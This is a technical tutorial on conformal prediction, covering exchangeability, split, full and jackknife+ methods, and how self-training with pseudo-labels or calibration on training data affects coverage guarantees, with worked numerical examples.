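# Exchangeability and distribution shift when models label their own unlabelled data

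## Conformal prediction, exchangeability and self-training

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to a predictive model's output. It returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. The method works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and assumes only that the data are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information.

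When labels are scarce, self-training uses a model trained on a small labelled dataset to label a large unlabelled one. Further training then uses those labels as if a person had supplied them. Conformal prediction can provide an error guarantee for a self-trained model, but it requires the data points it compares to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Self-training can violate this requirement because it treats some points differently from others.

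### Exchangeability

Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Shafer and Vovk (2008) illustrate this in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* with n values written on tiles and shaken in a bag. Someone who opens the bag learns the values but not the order in which they came, and under exchangeability every order is equally likely. In conformal prediction, each Z is a data point, an input x together with its label y.

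Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and another lands tails with probability 0.9. If we pick one at random and toss it twice, two heads have probability 0.41, two tails also 0.41, and each of the mixed results 0.09. The tosses are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities the same. They are not independent, because a first head makes it likely that the coin is biased towards heads, which raises the chance of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. Dependence can also lower the chance of a repeat. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement are exchangeable, but each ace dealt makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

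Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, as Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020) point out in *Conformal Prediction*, but here too the reverse fails, because variables with the same distribution need not be exchangeable. Let U be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, let the first variable be U, and let the second be U + 1, with 3 replaced by 0. The possible pairs are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Each variable is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so their distributions are identical. They are not exchangeable, because (0, 1) occurs a third of the time and (1, 0) never does. The second variable is also larger in two cases out of three, whereas under exchangeability it would be larger in one out of two. This imbalance is damaging for conformal prediction, which works entirely by ranking, and a check that two groups of points have the same distribution would not detect it.

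### Split conformal prediction

The usual form of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction, named for splitting the data into a training set and a calibration set.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and hold back the other n points as the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse label y fits input x according to the model. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model assigns to y will do. For a model that predicts a number, the usual choice is the distance between y and the prediction.
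3. Compute the score of every calibration point, using its true label.
4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Here α is the tolerated rate of error. If k comes out larger than n, set q to infinity.
5. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The calibration set has to be separate because models overfit. Scores on the training points tend to be too low, and a threshold taken from them would shut out too many true labels on fresh inputs. (A costlier variant, full conformal prediction, avoids the split by training on all the points, the new one included.)

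To prove that the procedure works, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input with its true label, which is not yet known. The score function depends only on the training data, so if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable given the training data, all n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among them is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1.

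The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. This happens when fewer than k calibration scores lie below Sₙ₊₁, which means its rank is at most k. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), and k is the smallest whole number for which this fraction is at least 1 − α. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is therefore at least 1 − α.

The argument does not assume that the model is good, that the data distribution has a particular shape, or that the calibration set is large. With a bad model, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets are large. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with another.

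Take nine calibration scores and α = 0.2:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.61, 0.90

Here k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the 8th smallest score, 0.61. Suppose the model assigns a new picture the probabilities 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". The scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}. Before anyone draws the data, the new true-label score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it falls among the 8 lowest with probability 0.8, exactly the target.

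The n + 1 in the formula matters most when n is small. With ten calibration points and α = 0.2, the formula sets the threshold at the 9th smallest score, which gives a coverage of 9/11, about 0.82. The 8th smallest score has exactly 80% of the calibration scores at or below it, but a new score falls at or below it with probability only 8/11, about 0.73. With nine points and a coverage target of 95%, k is 10, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label, because nine scores are too few to guarantee 95% coverage with a finite threshold.

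Angelopoulos and colleagues require only that the calibration and test points remain exchangeable given the training data. Full independence between the training data and everything else is sufficient, but a random split of one exchangeable dataset also meets this requirement.

### Where the guarantee stops

This guarantee is usually called marginal coverage. The probability of at least 1 − α is an average over random draws of the calibration set, the new input and its label, so coverage can be well below 1 − α for particular calibration sets, inputs or labels.

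A model that reads X-rays from two hospitals, each of which sends half of the images, can meet a 90% coverage guarantee with 100% coverage at one hospital and 80% at the other. If the groups are few and fixed in advance, computing a separate threshold from each group's calibration points fixes this by giving coverage of 1 − α within each group.

No such remedy exists for individual inputs when the inputs vary continuously. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method which guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must include each possible label at each input with probability at least 1 − α. A finite dataset cannot rule out a small probability of seeing one specific x with an arbitrary label, so the method has to allow for every label. For numerical labels, this makes the prediction intervals infinitely long most of the time.

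High average coverage across classes also doesn't guarantee high coverage for any one class. If a disease affects 2% of patients, prediction sets that always leave it out can still reach 98% coverage.

The calibration set is random, so the long-run coverage with the threshold it fixes may be above or below the target. For independent draws from one distribution, with no ties and with (1 − α)(n + 1) a whole number, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). In the example with nine scores, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and roughly one calibration set in five gives a long-run coverage below 70%. With 999 points, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013. A user who wants protection against an unlucky draw can run the procedure at a slightly smaller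 α. These results require independent draws. If the data are only exchangeable, the coverage given the calibration set may stay far from the target however many points there are, because a single random event may affect the whole sample, as with the coin picked at random.

Shafer and Vovk point out that the 95% describes the procedure, and is a full-fledged probability for a single prediction only before the data arrive. Afterwards, the prediction set itself may show whether it is right. In a problem with two labels, a set that contains both is certainly right and an empty set is certainly wrong. A method with valid 95% coverage can produce both kinds of set.

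### Confidence calibration

"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. A classifier's confidence on an input is the probability it assigns to its top label. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often that label is correct, so that among inputs with confidence near 0.8, the top label is correct about 80% of the time.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort N labelled test inputs into bins by confidence. For each bin b, which holds n_b inputs, take the average confidence conf(b) and the share of correct top labels acc(b). Then

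ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If two labels are equally common, a model that always assigns each a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

Valid coverage also does not depend on a low ECE. Suppose a classifier for two labels has confidence 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and is right on 90% and 60% of them respectively. Its ECE is zero. Dividing its logits, the raw outputs from which it computes probabilities, by a temperature of 1/4 leaves its top labels and accuracy unchanged, but raises the confidences to 0.9998 and 0.835 and the ECE to about 0.17.

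The temperature change leaves the prediction sets in this two-label example unchanged. Suppose α is 0.1 and the calibration set is large, with scores in their expected proportions. Before the change, the true-label scores are 0.1 for 45% of the points, 0.4 for 30%, 0.6 for 20% and 0.9 for 5%, so the threshold is 0.6. Every input with confidence 0.6 receives both labels, every input with confidence 0.9 receives only its top label, and coverage is 95% (above the target because of the many ties). After the change, the four scores are 0.0002, 0.165, 0.835 and 0.9998. Their order is the same, so the threshold moves to 0.835 and each set keeps the same labels. Shafer and Vovk state the general rule that transforming the scores without changing their order does not change the prediction regions. With three or more labels, a temperature can reorder scores between inputs, and the sets may then grow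 or shrink. Coverage is still valid, provided the calibration points were not used to choose the temperature.

### A round of self-training

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled images and a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones. It trains a model on the labelled images, runs it on the pool, and records the model's top label for each pool image as a pseudo-label. It then trains again, either from scratch or from the existing model, on the true labels and pseudo-labels together. These steps make up one round of self-training. Many teams keep only the pseudo-labels whose confidence exceeds some cutoff, such as 0.95, and many repeat the process, with each new model relabelling the pool for the next.

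If the first model has an error rate β of 10% on the pool, 5,000 of the pseudo-labels are wrong, five times the number of true labels in the project, and the team cannot tell which. Shafer and Vovk describe conformal prediction for a setting where the predictor receives each true label before making the next prediction. Self-training has no such feedback, so a wrong pseudo-label can stay in the training data and strengthen the error that produced it, which is known as confirmation bias.

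A data point in such a project can have four roles.

| Role | What training uses | What the point is for |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training point | The input and its true label | Fitting the model |
| Calibration point | Nothing | Its true-label score helps to fix the threshold |
| Member of the unlabelled pool | The input and a pseudo-label | Further fitting; the next round may relabel it |
| Test point | Nothing | It receives a prediction set, and its true label decides whether the set covers |

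Projects often depart from the clean case in the table. A team that has all its test inputs in advance may add them to the pool. A team short of labels may want to calibrate on points from the pool, using pseudo-labels in place of true ones. In both cases, training uses points that are also used for testing or calibration. The proof above assumed no such overlap, so it no longer applies as it stands.

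The phrase "a model labels data it was trained on" can also describe three different situations, and the difference matters. A photograph of a fox can serve as an example.

In the first case, the model was trained on the photograph with the label "fox" and now labels it again. The model may have memorised that label, in which case the score of the true label is lower than it would be on a fresh photograph of the same animal.

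Training may instead have used the photograph without a label, perhaps to learn general features of images or to compute an average brightness for rescaling. The photograph then influences the fitted model, but no training step pushed the model towards one label for it over another.

In the remaining case, self-training proper, an earlier version of the model wrongly labelled the photograph "dog", and training then raised the probability of "dog" on the same photograph. This lowered the nonconformity score of "dog" and raised that of the true label, the reverse of what happens when a model memorises a true label.

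One pipeline can contain all three. A team may first train on all 51,000 images without using labels, then on the 1,000 true labels, then on the pseudo-labels, and finally have the model label the whole collection. A coverage figure for that collection would mix images where training favoured the true label with images where it favoured the model's own earlier label.

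## When training on the data leaves the scores exchangeable

A model can train on its calibration and test points without losing the coverage guarantee of split conformal prediction, as long as training treats both groups alike. The proof requires the true-label scores to be exchangeable, and treating the groups alike keeps them exchangeable. The guarantee fails when training treats the two groups differently.

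### Scores on the training data

A threshold taken from training points is too low, and memorisation makes it far too low. Suppose a network has memorised its 1,000 labelled images and gives every true label a probability above 0.999. All 1,000 nonconformity scores are then below 0.001, and so is the threshold. The prediction set for a new image includes a label only if the network gives it a probability above 0.999. The network is rarely that confident on new images, so most of its sets are empty, even if its top label is usually right.

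Barber, Candès and colleagues simulated this failure with least-squares regression in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019). They used 100 training points, aimed for 90% coverage and raised the number of input variables from 5 to 200. With 100 or more variables, the fitted function passes through every training point. The training errors are all zero, so the prediction intervals have no width and coverage is zero.

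Training on true labels does less harm if the model barely depends on any single point. Suppose that leaving out one training point moves the prediction at that point by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − ν, and that the same holds for the prediction at a new point. Barber and colleagues prove that intervals based on training errors, widened by 2ε on each side, then have coverage of at least 1 − α − 4√ν. This condition is demanding, since even ν = 0.0001 puts the bound four percentage points below the target of 1 − α. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, is stable in this sense, but nearest-neighbour methods generally are not, because every training point is its own nearest neighbour.

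### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, which also trains on the test point, relies on a symmetry condition. If s((x, y); D) is the score of the point (x, y) under a model trained on the dataset D, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the score symmetric when reordering D never changes it. For scores that measure a model's error, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states this as a condition on the training algorithm, which must return the same fitted function whatever the order of the training points.

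Neural networks do not strictly meet this condition, because the order of the training batches affects the final weights. Shuffling all the data before training is enough to keep the scores exchangeable, since each point is then equally likely to take any place in the order. An algorithm that gives more weight to recent points violates the condition.

For a new input x with an unknown label, the procedure runs as follows.

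1. Pick a candidate label y and add (x, y) to the n labelled points.
2. Train the model on all n + 1 points.
3. Compute the score of every one of these points under that model.
4. Keep y if the score of (x, y) is at most the k-th smallest of the other n scores, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before.
5. Repeat with the next candidate, training afresh each time.

In the run where the candidate label is the true one, the model trains on n + 1 exchangeable points and treats them all alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the ranking argument for split conformal prediction applies. The true label is therefore in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. The runs with false labels affect only the size of the set.

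Full conformal prediction keeps its coverage even when the model memorises everything, because training treats all the points symmetrically, but the prediction sets become useless. The model fits the candidate label perfectly, whatever it is, along with the other n labels, so all the scores are zero and no label is excluded. In the least-squares simulation, full conformal intervals are infinitely long once there are more variables than training points, unless the user limits them to a finite range. A threshold set from the same fitted function's training errors gives zero coverage, compared with 100% for full conformal prediction.

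The method also requires a lot of computation. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, it takes 100,000 training runs. For numerical labels, no finite number of runs can try every value. In *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, Barber considers a shortcut that trains only on candidates from a grid of rounded values. This breaks the symmetry between the points, because the test point has a rounded label in training while the other n points keep their exact ones, so the guarantee no longer applies. Rounding all n + 1 labels for training restores it.

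### Learning from calibration and test inputs together

Full conformal prediction has to try every candidate label because it trains on the test point with a label. A model that uses only the test inputs can avoid this search. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) studies the transductive setting, in which all the test inputs are available in advance. The predictor trains on a separate labelled dataset and on the inputs, without labels, of n calibration points and m test points. Permuting these n + m inputs must not change the fitted predictor. The separate labelled dataset may come from a different distribution, and the algorithm may use it in any way.

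Under this condition, swapping a calibration point with a test point swaps their scores but does not change the model. If the n + m points are exchangeable, their scores are too, and the usual threshold gives coverage of at least 1 − α for each test point.

Gazin and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 5,000 labelled training points, 75 calibration points and 75 test points. The training inputs were on a different scale from the calibration and test inputs. One predictor ignored the change of scale. A second discarded the training points and split the calibration set in half. A third used the calibration and test inputs, without their labels, to translate between the scales. All three reached the target coverage, but the third gave much more accurate intervals.

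Using the inputs in this way makes every score depend on all the inputs through the fitted model. The scores are still exchangeable, but they are no longer independent, so the results on coverage for a given calibration set no longer apply. Gazin and colleagues describe how the errors are distributed over the whole batch of m test points. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, and the first test score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Once a test score falls into a gap, the next one is more likely to fall there too, as in an urn where every ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If there are no ties, the resulting distribution depends only on n and m, whatever the model and the data.

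This law gives a bound on the share of test points whose prediction sets miss the true label. With 75 calibration and 75 test points, the bound gives 80% confidence that this share exceeds α by at most about 0.20, for all α at once. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 0.055. The bound also applies if a team reports predictions only for selected inputs, such as those with a high predicted value. The selection rule must be symmetric in the calibration and test inputs, and the team must compute the threshold from the selected calibration points.

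Self-training can meet the same condition. Suppose a team trains a first model on its labelled training data, puts all the calibration and test inputs into the unlabelled pool, assigns pseudo-labels and trains again. Each pseudo-label depends only on the input and the first model, so swapping a calibration input with a test input leaves the pool unchanged. Further rounds of relabelling preserve this symmetry, as does a confidence cutoff that applies equally to both groups. The guarantee holds even if many pseudo-labels are wrong.

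The team must not use the true calibration labels in this process until it computes the final scores. If it picks the confidence cutoff that gives the highest accuracy on the calibration points, it has used those labels to fit the model without doing anything comparable with the test points.

*Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result for linked data points. In a citation network, for example, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A graph neural network predicts a node's label from its features and those of its neighbours, so training uses the features and links of the calibration and test nodes, but not their labels.

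The permutation-invariance condition requires that permuting the calibration and test nodes, together with their links, does not change the score function. Graph neural networks typically satisfy it because they use the nodes' features and links but not their numbering.

The graph is fixed, and a random draw assigns its nodes to training, calibration and testing. In the key lemma, only the division into calibration and test nodes varies. The trained model and the scores of all n + m calibration and test nodes are then fixed, and the calibration scores are a simple random sample of n of those scores. Suppose four nodes have the true-label scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and we randomly choose three for calibration and use the other for testing. With α = 0.25, the threshold is the largest of the three calibration scores. The prediction set misses the true label only if the test node is the one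 with score 0.9, which happens one time in four.

The resulting theorem gives coverage of at least 1 − α for every test node. If there are no ties, it also gives the exact distribution of the share of test nodes covered, so a team can work out how many calibration nodes it needs. The nodes' features and labels may depend on one another in any way, because the argument uses only the randomness of the draw. The theorem would not apply if the calibration nodes were the oldest papers in the network and the test nodes were the newest.

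Huang and colleagues report that their method reached the target coverage on 15 datasets. A correction step adjusts each node's prediction using its neighbours, which made the prediction sets up to 74% smaller than those from plain conformal prediction.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers that label each pixel of an aerial or satellite image from a small patch around it. The patches overlap, so those used for training contain pixels from the calibration and test sets. In *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove that the scores remain exchangeable under the same kind of condition, and their experiments on three standard images confirmed the coverage.

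### Which combinations keep the guarantee

The table lists the possible combinations, assuming that the calibration and test points are exchangeable before training and that the team uses the true calibration labels to compute the threshold. Calibrating on pseudo-labels adds a separate error.

| Calibration points | Test points outside the training data | Test points in the pool with pseudo-labels |
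|---|---|---|
| Outside the training data | **Holds.** This is ordinary split conformal prediction. | **No guarantee.** Wrong pseudo-labels raise the true-label scores of test points only. |
| In training with true labels | **No guarantee.** Calibration scores are too low, and so is the threshold. | **No guarantee.** The threshold is too low, and wrong pseudo-labels raise the test scores. |
| In the pool with pseudo-labels | **No guarantee.** The threshold may be too high or too low. | **Holds** if training treats both groups alike and never uses the true calibration labels. |

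An invented example shows how large the effects can be. A classifier with ten possible labels is right on 80% of inputs, and α is 0.1. Training continues until the model has memorised its pseudo-labels, so it gives each pool input's pseudo-label a probability above 0.99 and the other nine labels a combined probability below 0.01. The true-label score is therefore below 0.01 for 80% of the pool and above 0.99 for the other 20%. Both the calibration set and the test set are large.

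If both groups were in the pool, the threshold has to lie above 90% of the calibration scores, which puts it in the middle of the scores above 0.99, say at 0.9995. The prediction sets then cover all the test points with correct pseudo-labels and half of those with wrong ones, which gives 80% + 10% = 90%. To do so, they must include labels with probabilities as low as 0.0005. If these tiny probabilities are unrelated to the truth, each set includes about half of the nine labels other than the pseudo-label, and the average set has about 5.5 of the ten labels.

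Now suppose only the test points were in the pool. The calibration scores come from fresh inputs, on which the model is less extreme, and the threshold might be 0.85. Every test point with a wrong pseudo-label has a true-label score above 0.99, so its set leaves out the true label. Coverage falls to about 80%, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. Choosing a smaller α has no effect until the threshold exceeds 0.99. Each set contains only the pseudo-label, so the predictions look precise even though the guarantee has failed.

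If the pool contained the calibration points but not the test points, coverage may be too high or too low, depending on whether the error rate β is above or below α. With β = 20%, the threshold is again 0.9995, and fresh test inputs get very large sets with coverage close to 100%. With β = 5%, more than 90% of the calibration scores lie below 0.01, so the threshold does too. A fresh input's true label then needs a probability above 0.99 to enter the set, and coverage may be far below 90%.

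In the remaining combination, the model has memorised true labels for the calibration points and pseudo-labels for the test points. The threshold is close to zero, so the prediction sets miss the true label wherever the pseudo-label is wrong. If the scores of the correctly labelled test points have the same distribution as the calibration scores, the sets also miss the true label for a tenth of these points, and coverage is 72%.

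If a language model is calibrated on a public benchmark, it may already have seen the calibration questions with their true answers in its pretraining data. If it has memorised some of these answers, its scores on the benchmark are lower than on new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.98 on 90% of the benchmark. The threshold for 90% coverage is then about 0.02 at most, so the correct answer to a new question is included in the prediction set only if the model gives it a probability of about 0.98 or more. Coverage on new questions falls below the target by an amount that depends on how much the model memorised.

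Testing on the same benchmark will not reveal the shortfall in coverage. Pretraining included the answers to all of its questions, so if the developer splits them at random, calibrates on one half and tests on the other, the scores are exchangeable and the measured coverage will be close to 90%. The guarantee is valid, but only for questions from that benchmark. Testing on new questions, written after the pretraining data ended, would reveal the shortfall.

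### Out-of-fold scores

A team with few labels may not want to set some aside for calibration. Out-of-fold scoring lets it use every labelled point for both training and calibration. The team divides the points into K groups, or folds, and trains K models, each leaving out a different fold. Each model then scores the points in the fold it left out. When each fold holds a single point, the method is called the jackknife.

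The classic jackknife takes its margin of error from these out-of-fold scores but centres the interval on the prediction of a model trained on all n points. The calibration errors therefore come from models trained on n − 1 points, while the test error comes from a model trained on one more. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that is always less accurate with n points than with n − 1, and the jackknife has zero coverage for it. The jackknife also failed in a less contrived case, their least-squares simulation with 100 variables and 100 training points. The fit is very unstable in that setting, and the intervals covered only about half of the test points.

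Their jackknife+ removes the inequality by comparing each labelled point with the new point under a model trained on neither. Let μ₋ᵢ be the model trained without point i, and let Rᵢ = |yᵢ − μ₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| be its error on that point. For a new input x, the interval runs from the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. For classification, Barber describes a version that works with any score. It keeps label y if, for at least α(n + 1) of the labelled points, the score of (x, y) is no larger than that point's out-of-fold score under the same model.

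The guarantee is weaker than for split conformal prediction, with coverage of at least 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α. This is because each comparison uses a different model, so the comparisons may not give a consistent ranking. For example, point A can have a larger error than B, B a larger error than C, and C a larger error than A.

The proof treats the comparisons as a tournament. Imagine that the new point's true label is available, and for every pair among the n + 1 points train a model without either of them. The point with the larger error wins. Call a point strange if it wins at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its games. A strange point loses at most α(n + 1) − 1 games. If there are s strange points, they play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and each of these games has a strange loser, so

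s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s · (α(n + 1) − 1).

For s above zero, this gives s ≤ 2α(n + 1) − 1, so the fraction of points that are strange is less than 2α. By exchangeability, the new point is strange with probability at most 2α. The interval can miss the true value only if the new point is strange, so it misses with probability at most 2α.

Barber and colleagues show that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions, because coverage comes close to 1 − 2α for some combinations of data and algorithm when n is large. In practice the loss is usually small. On three real datasets, with 200 training points and three kinds of model, jackknife+ had coverage very close to its 90% target. Barber and colleagues also prove that coverage is close to 1 − α if removing one training point rarely changes the prediction at a new point by much.

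The jackknife+ requires training n models, which is often too many. Its K-fold version, CV+, requires only K, and its coverage is at least 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 200 points and α = 0.1, this bound is only 70%, although coverage in the experiments was again near the target. A more conservative variant, the jackknife-minmax, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, but its intervals are generally wider than necessary.

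To hold out a point in self-training, the team must leave its label out of the whole process. If the first model trained on that label, its pseudo-labels carry information about the label into the final model, even if the final round leaves the point out. When the unlabelled pool includes the test input, it should also include the held-out input, without its true label. If the team holds out one point at a time, training then treats the two points in each comparison alike, and the tournament argument still applies. This approach requires a complete run of self-training for every labelled point.

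### A method built for unequal use

*Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection* (Han, Xu and Guan, 2023) uses out-of-fold comparisons in a method that deliberately treats labelled and test points differently. It trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with the test points as an extra class. Each tree learns to separate the labelled classes from one another and from the test points. An input that resembles none of the labelled classes can then receive an empty prediction set, which marks it as a likely outlier.

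The trees treat the points unequally, because they learn true classes for the labelled points and the class "test" for the others. To compare a test point with a labelled point of class k, Han and colleagues therefore use only the trees that trained on neither point. This requires no retraining, because each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which omits any given point about 37% of the time. The technique comes from *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020), which adapts jackknife+ to models that average over random samples. A neural network trained once on the whole pool has no comparable parts that trained without a given pair of points.

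The prediction set for a test point includes class k unless the point fits that class worse than nearly all of the class's labelled points. For each known class, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α, or 90% when α = 0.05, even if class proportions differ between the training and test data or new classes appear. On three image datasets, the observed error rates on known classes were between 3.8% and 5.1%, both with outliers and with changed class proportions.

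Han and colleagues also compared the forest with an earlier method, BCOPS, which also uses the test inputs but sets aside half of the data for calibration. On handwritten digits, where the training data contained only 0 to 5 and the test data contained all ten digits, 9% of the forest's sets contained a wrong label, compared with 24% for BCOPS. The forest's guarantee requires the inputs within each known class to have the same distribution in training and testing. It would not apply if, for example, the test digits came from people with a different style of handwriting.

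## Calibrating on the model's own labels

So far, the team has computed the threshold from the true labels of the calibration points. A team with few labels and many unlabelled inputs may want to use the model's top labels instead. The conformal guarantee still holds, but for the label the model would choose rather than the true one. Coverage of the true label can fall below the target by as much as the model's error rate β.

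We assume that the model is fixed and was trained without the calibration or test inputs, to separate this problem from the problem of in-sample scores.

### What the guarantee now covers

Let ŷ(x) denote the model's top label on input x. The team cannot compute the true-label score Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for each calibration point, so it uses the top-label score Tᵢ = s(Xᵢ, ŷ(Xᵢ)) instead. Its threshold q′ is the k-th smallest of T₁, …, Tₙ, with k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as before.

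A pseudo-label depends only on its input and the fixed model, so if the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, the top-label scores T₁, …, Tₙ₊₁ are too. The ranking argument then shows that Tₙ₊₁ ≤ q′ with probability at least 1 − α, so the prediction set contains the model's top label with at least that probability. This does not guarantee coverage of the true label, because Sₙ₊₁ does not belong to this exchangeable sequence. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, describes the same mismatch for calibration data that contain outliers, where the calibration points are exchangeable among themselves but not with the clean test point.

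With the usual scores for classifiers, the top label has the lowest score, so each Tᵢ is at most Sᵢ. The two are equal where the model is right, and Tᵢ is normally smaller where it is wrong. The threshold q′ therefore cannot exceed the threshold q from the true labels, and every prediction set made with q′ is contained in the set that q would have given.

The earlier example with nine calibration scores shows the effect. The three largest scores were 0.48, 0.61 and 0.90, and the threshold was the 8th smallest, 0.61. Suppose the model was wrong on the two points that scored 0.61 and 0.90, and gave its top labels for them probabilities of 0.58 and 0.85. Using those top labels as pseudo-labels changes the two scores to 0.42 and 0.15, so the threshold, still the 8th smallest score, falls to 0.42. For the picture whose prediction set was {cat, dog}, the lowest score of any label is 0.45, so its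 prediction set is now empty.

### The two bounds

The prediction set can miss the true label only if it leaves out the model's top label or the top label is wrong. The first happens with probability at most α and the second with probability β, so the probability of at least one is at most α + β (the union bound). True coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − β. This holds for any score and any dependence between the two events.

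The upper bound uses the fact that the top label has the lowest score. If the top label is outside the set, so is every other label, and the set is empty. The set can therefore contain the true label only when it also contains the top label. If no two top-label scores are equal, this has probability at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Together,

1 − α − β ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

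The lower bound of 1 − α − β is weak. Always returning only the top label, without conformal prediction, gives a coverage of exactly 1 − β, which is higher. Calibration on pseudo-labels controls the share of empty sets, keeping it at or below α. An empty set never contains the true label, so these sets only reduce coverage.

Pseudo-labels are not a good substitute for true labels, even though ties can lift coverage above the upper bound. The earlier two-label classifier has confidence 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and is right on 90% and 60% of them, respectively. With α = 0.1, calibrating on true labels gave 95% coverage. Calibrating on the classifier's top labels gives scores of 0.1 and 0.4, each for half of the points, so the threshold is 0.4. Each prediction set then contains only the top label, so coverage equals the classifier's accuracy, 75%.

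The union bound used to prove the lower bound refers only to the new input. The proof would fail if it instead assumed that the calibration point whose score became the threshold has a correct pseudo-label with probability 1 − β. That probability applies to a point chosen in advance, but the scores determine which point sets the threshold. This point has an unusually high score, which means the model has low confidence in its pseudo-label and is probably wrong more often than average.

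### Where coverage falls between the bounds

True coverage equals the share of inputs with non-empty sets minus the share whose sets contain only wrong labels. The size of this second share depends on which inputs the model gets wrong and whether their sets contain other labels.

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the calibration set is large, and there are no ties. If the score is one minus the label's probability, the prediction sets are empty for the 10% of inputs on which the model is least confident. If all the model's errors are among those inputs, every non-empty set contains the true label and coverage is 90%. If the model is instead confident on every input it gets wrong, and the sets for those inputs contain only the wrong label, coverage is 85%.

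When errors are common, calibrating on pseudo-labels can push coverage well below the target, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right and its confidence is low on errors. For example, a perfectly calibrated two-label classifier whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 is right on 75% of inputs. With true labels and α = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.68. Inputs with confidence below 0.68, about 37% of the total, receive both labels, and coverage is 90%. With pseudo-labels, the threshold is 0.45. The sets are empty where confidence is below 0.55 and contain only the top label elsewhere, so coverage is about 70%.

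Coverage likewise cannot exceed accuracy for any two-label classifier with this score. The top label has a probability of at least 0.5, so its score is at most 0.5, and the other label can enter a set only in an exact tie. With more labels, the limit still applies if the model gives its top label a probability above 0.5 on most inputs, since only one label can enter a set when the threshold is below 0.5. A classifier with high confidence and 80% accuracy then has a coverage of at most 80%, whatever α the team picks.

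Suppose a model classifies people as men or women by height, and it classifies a 185 cm tall woman as a man. If the calibration set uses her true label, her score is high and helps raise the threshold. If it uses the model's label, she counts as a correctly classified man, and her score is low.

The choice of score changes which inputs receive empty sets. A common alternative, the score for adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the model's probabilities from the top label down to and including y. The top label still has the lowest score, so both bounds apply, but that score is now its probability, which is highest where the model is most confident. In the example with evenly spread confidence, the threshold is 0.95, and the empty sets fall on inputs with confidence above 0.95, where the model is nearly always right. Coverage is 65.25%, barely above the lower bound of 65%. (Software often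 adds the top label to an empty set, which would raise coverage to 75% here.)

With many labels, APS can do much better. At a threshold of 0.97, the picture of the cat gets both "cat" and "dog", because their probabilities add up to 0.95. Uncertain inputs then get sets of several labels, which often contain the true label even when the top one is wrong.

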